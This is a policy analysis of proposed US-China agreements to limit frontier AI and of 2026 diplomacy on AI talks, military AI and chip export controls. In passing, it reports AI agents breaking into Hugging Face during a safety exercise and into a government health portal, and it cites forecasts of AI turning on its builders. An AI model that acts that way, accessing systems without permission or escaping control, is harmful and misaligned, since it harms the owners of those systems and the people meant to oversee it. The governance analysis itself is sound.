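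The critic says that a country whose economy relied less on AI could start a round of mutual destruction and come out ahead, and that an unstable leader might start one for no good reason. The threat of mutual destruction would be weakest against the country that depended least on AI. The stakes are very high in Kokotajlo's scenario, where by the later 2030s AI does most of the work and only 8% of Americans have jobs.

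Vulnerable data centres could also make a crisis more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, whose owners can wait before responding. Data centres cannot survive one, so during a false alarm each side may feel pressure to act before it loses them. But a mistaken attack on empty buildings would kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear attack.

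Scher and colleagues' draft deals with the lack of a signal by legally presuming that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors could then establish a breach by counting chips or measuring a training run, without agreeing on how dangerous the model was. But the presumption covers a run slightly above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as well as an enormous one, and no government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over a slight excess. The draft also requires force to be necessary and proportionate, so a government would still have to judge how dangerous the project is, which experts dispute.

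### A bargain that suits the laggard

In *AI 2040*, China consents partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. It also shares American worries about losing control of AI. The critic, who puts the American lead at about eight months, is unsure that China will be losing, and notes that it is ahead in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, among other things. Even if China were about to fall decisively behind, a confident government might not believe it, and would then see no need for such an intrusive agreement.

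The author who replied conceded that this would significantly undermine the argument for China's interest, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, because "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". That holds for either country, but both have to sign at the same time, and the leaders of whichever country is ahead have a reason to refuse. An agreement is most likely when neither country knows which is ahead, or when both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

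Kokotajlo relies on the second of these. When Rodriguez and Cox asked him how the situation compares with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, he saw a similarity in the leading power restraining itself to get a deal. That overstates the similarity, since the NPT put no limit on the American arsenal. He stressed that nuclear weapons almost never harm their owners by accident, whereas he thinks it more likely than not, under current conditions, that advanced AI would turn on the people who built it. He added that a president could use superintelligence, but not nuclear weapons, to become a dictator at home.

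Both are reasons for a leader to accept limits, but only a leader who believes them will act on them. Kokotajlo prefers to compare an AI agreement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials stayed in constant contact even as Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. He expects an agreement to likewise involve hundreds of officials on each side. But that alliance had a common enemy and broke down soon after the enemy's defeat. For the comparison to hold, Washington and Beijing would have to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy.

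The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on the same belief. They acknowledge that it gives up the American lead, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. Replying to the objection that China would cheat, MIRI predicts that leaders who shared its fears would accept very intrusive inspections, spend billions of dollars to improve them, and threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure in other countries that they could not inspect. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat might work on a third country, but against a nuclear-armed peer it would be a threat of war, which the peer would believe only if it thought the other government really expected extinction. The treaty would therefore depend on fear of extinction both to get signed and to make its threats credible.

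### Counting computing or judging ability

The National Institute for Public Policy, which thinks a limit would favour China, also objects that counting and capping does not suit AI. Nuclear treaties could count warheads because a warhead does the same damage from one year to the next, whereas the work that a given amount of computing can do keeps growing.

The draft's own figures support the objection. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level, and that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. If the yearly trend continued for five years, a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling would match a run of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP using today's methods, some 12 times the size of GPT-4's. To keep the same ability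 out of reach, the Council would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A legal, unmonitored set of 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about three days.

The draft agreement would slow the improvement itself by banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would test models trained under the ceiling to see whether capabilities were still rising. In an emergency, the director of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which either peer could end the change. These measures answer the objection only as far as governments can police research, and MIRI says it does not yet have a precise definition of what it wants to ban.

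A long freeze would also leave inspectors unsure what a hidden project could do, since nobody would be building comparable models legally. Some readers suggested that the authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a cheater might have. MIRI has mixed feelings about this, because the project could be sensible security testing or could lead careful governments into the danger they were trying to avoid.

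*AI 2040* proposes limiting what an AI system can do, which is closer to what governments worry about than a limit on computing. But regulators would have to rely on tests and judgement, and Chinese and American experts may interpret the same tests differently. A limit on computing is easier to check and would produce fewer disputes, but it gradually becomes a less reliable guide to what a system can do.

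The two designs also take opposite approaches to publishing research. *AI 2040* requires companies to publish theirs, so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and no small group keeps the best AI to itself. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication has driven most of the field's progress, citing Google's decision to publish the transformer. One author agreed that secrecy would have some benefits but thought it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. If governments require publication, chips become the main barrier between third countries and dangerous AI. If they suppress the research, researchers everywhere lose the right to work on a subject that the United States and China have defined.

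### Promises to everyone else

*AI 2040* brings in other countries at a later stage. They would follow the rules and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced, but would have almost no voting power. Astral Codex Ten says their membership is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. The plan describes worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy". Friedman replies that the plan assumes away another set of conflicts and treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put buildings instead of as governments with their own interests.

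Scher and colleagues expect pressure from the United States and China, access to chips and, where necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly every other country. They concede that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and other rich or well-armed states, will join only if it suits them. Groups outside any government are a separate problem. One reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying unwanted chips and hiring researchers. MIRI answered that chips would keep their value for legal uses, so there would be no large surplus, and that governments would fight smuggling as they do with materials for other weapons of mass destruction.

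The threats in both designs protect the peers from each other, but nothing comparable protects third countries if Washington and Beijing agree to keep the benefits for themselves. Article VI of the NPT has the same weakness, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about it for decades. In the draft treaty, the peers could even amend the rules without third countries.

Ordinary users are in a similar position. Under *AI 2040*, inspectors could read much of what passes through AI data centres, which the critic fears would let governments watch almost everything people do with AI. The plan reserves some computing for private use, but neither peer would lose anything if both ignored that rule. A commenter argues more generally that any plan to limit power has a close variant in which the governments running it keep more power, and that they would always prefer the variant.

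The author who replied argued that surveillance would be worse without an agreement, since fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it, and that the plan could also work with far more private use. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes that tracking chips must lead to a global police state. Tracking where chips are is much less intrusive than reading what they process, but the plan needs both because a forbidden training run can take place on chips in known locations.

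### Coherence and consent

A worked-out text lets readers check whether the parts of an agreement fit together. The draft treaty states its voting rule, so readers can see that an accused peer could block an inspection. The phone call between the two presidents shows where *AI 2040* has no rule. Such gaps can be hard to see in vaguer proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

Neither text can show that governments would agree to it. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for almost every article, but note that a precedent shows only that states have accepted a similar measure before, not that it will work for AI. States accepted those measures in separate treaties, and none accepted all of them together. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their agreement does not exist today.

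According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would. The scenario could therefore show that a wise American government might succeed, but not whether one will try. One critic could not tell which parts are forecasts and which are hopes, especially when the international body keeps making sensible decisions. The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt the plan or something like it. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. The first roadblock listed in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* is the first treaty falling through.

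Both groups suggest smaller steps that would test whether the governments are willing. Scher and colleagues would start with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then open secure lines between officials, report their most dangerous systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. Limits would follow once inspectors had tested their methods.

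Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American advances, so an American slowdown would slow China too. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up about six months after an American halt, which would leave Washington little time to wait for China's answer.

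## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits the development of AI or lets one country's inspectors into the other. Meanwhile, the United States has been restricting the supply of AI chips to China without China's consent.

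### The September summit

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the last official dialogue took place two years earlier.

The two leaders made the plan more specific at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the American fact sheet provides for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability.

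The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is almost the same but refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Beijing said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The disagreement is trivial, but the two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a single word, and they have yet to define an "incident".

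Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the November talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) accessing computers in either country without permission. This has already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

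Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Without such rules, a government might not learn of an incident in time to warn the other.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers. American officials would call it an accident, but they would say the same if they had ordered the attack. To be believed, they might have to hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, which could also reveal how good the model was at hacking. Coe and Vaynman identified a larger version of this problem in arms inspections, where the evidence that reassures a rival can also help it. Triolo accordingly thought the channel's durability would depend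 on how well it protected sensitive information.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the American preparations for the September agreement. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

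The exchange on testing could matter because limits like those in *AI 2040* would depend on both countries interpreting test results the same way, and comparing methods is a first step toward that. But each government would choose what to share, and laboratories have the most reason to withhold their most revealing tests, such as those for hacking or weapons knowledge.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi told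 Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A rule requiring people to be involved in every military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a program routing supplies, while a rule limited to "major" actions would not cover most uses of AI in combat. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

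Either version would be hard to verify. An observer watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. American policy is moving the same way. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, written for The Epoch Times, that the US defence secretary announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command" on 30 September, and that Congress has not passed two bills meant to preserve human judgement in the use of military AI.

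The understanding still has some value because it gives each government a statement to hold the other to, and neither gave up anything it has said it wants. But it is weak evidence on the question of strict standards, because the leaders agreed on a principle that nobody could check.

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report on Bessent's interview, does not mention whether the AI dialogue held its November session or whether the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce. A collapse of the trade talks could also end the AI dialogue.

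### What Washington refuses

Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He went further in Shenzhen, where, according to VOA, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Taken literally, that rules out an international inspectorate and any shared ceiling.

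Trump sounded different after he met Xi. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd's report, the source for these remarks, gives no details of the guardrails, and Trump may have meant only the understanding on military decisions. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", and a leader who believes that has little reason to accept a limit on the race itself.

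Bessent has been more consistent. He said on 20 November that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. In May he said he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were leading. He planned to put American practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Under that plan, the United States would write the rules and China would be one of the countries receiving them.

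The American lead therefore seems to make it easier to talk but harder to accept limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. But Chan said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What Beijing refuses

Beijing has been less blunt about AI. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, it said that the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). That wording puts development first, and Chinese officials did not offer to slow down in their statements after the three summits. They would have had little reason to, since China is behind and would be agreeing to stay behind.

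Chinese state media and commentators also explain the talks differently from Bessent. According to Asia Times (2026), they say the Trump administration sought a summit on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. So each country's public has heard that the other entered the talks out of weakness. Neither government admits to doubting that it will win, though such doubts would make limits easier to agree.

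Since 2019, China has refused to join the three-way negotiations on nuclear limits that Trump proposed with Russia. Its foreign ministry spokesman called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic," according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026, in French). Beijing cites the gap between the arsenals and proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

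Nothing has replaced New START since it expired in February. Trump says he wants a "modernized" treaty that includes China. On 19 November he, Xi and President Putin of Russia held their first three-way meeting and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

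Xi's statement at that meeting left out China's usual demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. This could be an early sign that China's position is changing, or just courtesy to two guests. Trump's account favours the second reading. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building warheads, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The demand he describes falls well short of equality, since the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China has now.

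China could make the same argument about AI chips. A freeze on the number of chips each country may own would leave China far behind for good, and it would presumably refuse, as it has on warheads. But an equal limit on the size of a training run would constrain the country with more chips first. If the nuclear record is any guide, Beijing would find a limit on runs much easier to accept than a limit on chip stocks.

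China has also broken off talks for unrelated reasons. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This year officials from the two countries have met quietly about American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing.

### Supply control without consent

The United States now applies a version of the NPT's supply rule to China. Most countries bound by the nuclear rule agreed to it when they joined the treaty, but China has made no such agreement on chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, explained their legal basis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). Five companies, in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, make most of the world's equipment for producing advanced chips.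 Nobody can make such chips without American technology, so Washington claims the right to control all of them, including those that a foreign company designs and a Taiwanese factory produces. The first Trump administration used this method against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration extended it to all of China in 2022.

The United States has changed its policy on which chips can be sold to China. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that earlier rules had allowed. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. McGuire called the policy "incoherent". In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip available to China, which could buy it only with a licence.

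Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power. From about 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips that China could not buy, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. McGuire said that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, could have legally trained a model entirely on American cloud services.

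On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

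The threshold is low. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about two years for one the size of GPT-4's, and 53 years for one of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Sites that share a workload count together, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting a run among them.

A cluster of 750 chips is also much too small for satellites to find, so the rule depends on paperwork. Exporters have to obtain records showing that a data centre has checked who ultimately owns its customers. If the data centre won't supply these records, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A Chinese company using a convincing front company might still pass these checks.

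The burden falls heavily on third countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports every month. The Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is roughly the information inspectors would want under an AI agreement.

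The American rule applies to customers because of their nationality, whatever they do with the chips, so it penalises China without giving Beijing a reason to open its data centres. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, China could earn access to chips by accepting inspection.

### How China reacts to imposed checks

China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 was a small test of how it would receive monitoring it had not agreed to. On 31 July, only weeks after Washington had let sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for chips that could report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The report of hidden American trackers in server shipments came soon afterwards. Although a tracker in a shipment is different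 from a back door in a chip, the report can only have added to Beijing's suspicions.

Chinese companies have since bought few H200s. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he is right, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power to avoid depending on American hardware. McGuire estimated that the H200s in question might add as much as China could produce in a year. But until this month Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, which would have made the H200 less attractive. If they still order few now that renting is harder, that will strengthen Bessent's explanation.

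Several proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on security features inside the chips, and the Nvidia episode suggests that China would reject any features designed only by American engineers. It would probably switch to its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to count because no American company would have sales records for them. The United States would be no more trusting of Chinese designs, since it spent years trying to keep Huawei's equipment out of other countries' phone networks.

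None of this shows that China would refuse inspection on equal terms. It accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules also bind the United States. The 2025 evidence concerns equipment made by a rival, under rules that applied only to China. China's response to monitoring devices that both governments had designed and tested together would be a fairer test, but neither government has proposed any.

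### How close the two countries are

Estimates of the gap depend greatly on whether they measure models or chips.

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | China 3–6 months behind | Sebastian Mallaby, interviewing McGuire |
| Best models | About 7 months | Assumption in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* |
| Best models | About 8 months | A critic of *AI 2040* |
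| Chip technology | "Probably many years" | Bessent |

The estimates of the gap in AI models agree fairly well, but they are judgements, and McGuire said he was not exactly sure how far behind China was. Bessent gave his figure as an official defending his government's chip policy. Still, few people dispute that the gap in chips is much wider. McGuire notes that Chinese companies themselves say a shortage of computing power holds them back.

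The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed small despite China's chip shortage, partly because a good model has not yet needed a huge number of chips. McGuire mentions private speculation that DeepSeek's effort actually cost around $500 million, which a state could easily pay. He expects the export controls to matter more as training costs rise, and thinks China could not make up for an American lead of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster. Mallaby doubts that a few months matter much, because a country that applies AI faster in its factories and armed forces could more than make up for the delay.

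At a panel reported by VOA, McGuire also said that the gap complicates any cooperation because the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

A wider American lead might not make an agreement more likely. A lead of two years might persuade China that it could not win, but it would also give Washington less reason to bargain.

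### Policing others, limiting each other, or neither

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Washington and Beijing have some of the same motives to cooperate on AI, since both worry about hackers and about people using AI to make biological weapons. They have just promised to discuss preventing nuclear proliferation.

On AI, however, they are competing for third countries. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The American chip rule makes Malaysia and Brazil responsible for what Chinese companies do in data centres there. Washington is policing third countries to hold back its peer, which is nearly the opposite of what the superpowers did. Bessent described the AI-based attacks that worry him as coming from Chinese models, so he treats China as the source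 of the problem that joint policing would have to solve.

The talks do not amount to arms control either. Arms control, even under the looser standard, requires a numerical limit or a banned item, and a way for each side to monitor the other. The September agreement includes none of these. Even the declaration of large training runs that Daley describes goes further than anything the two countries have accepted.

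The closest parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons, and the two governments took another nine years to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles. Rivals can therefore talk about accidents long before they are ready to accept inspections, but this example does not show that such talks lead to inspections. Governments may also have less than nine years to agree on limits for AI.

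Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The next practical step would be the domestic reporting rules that Triolo described, which either government could adopt without the other's permission.
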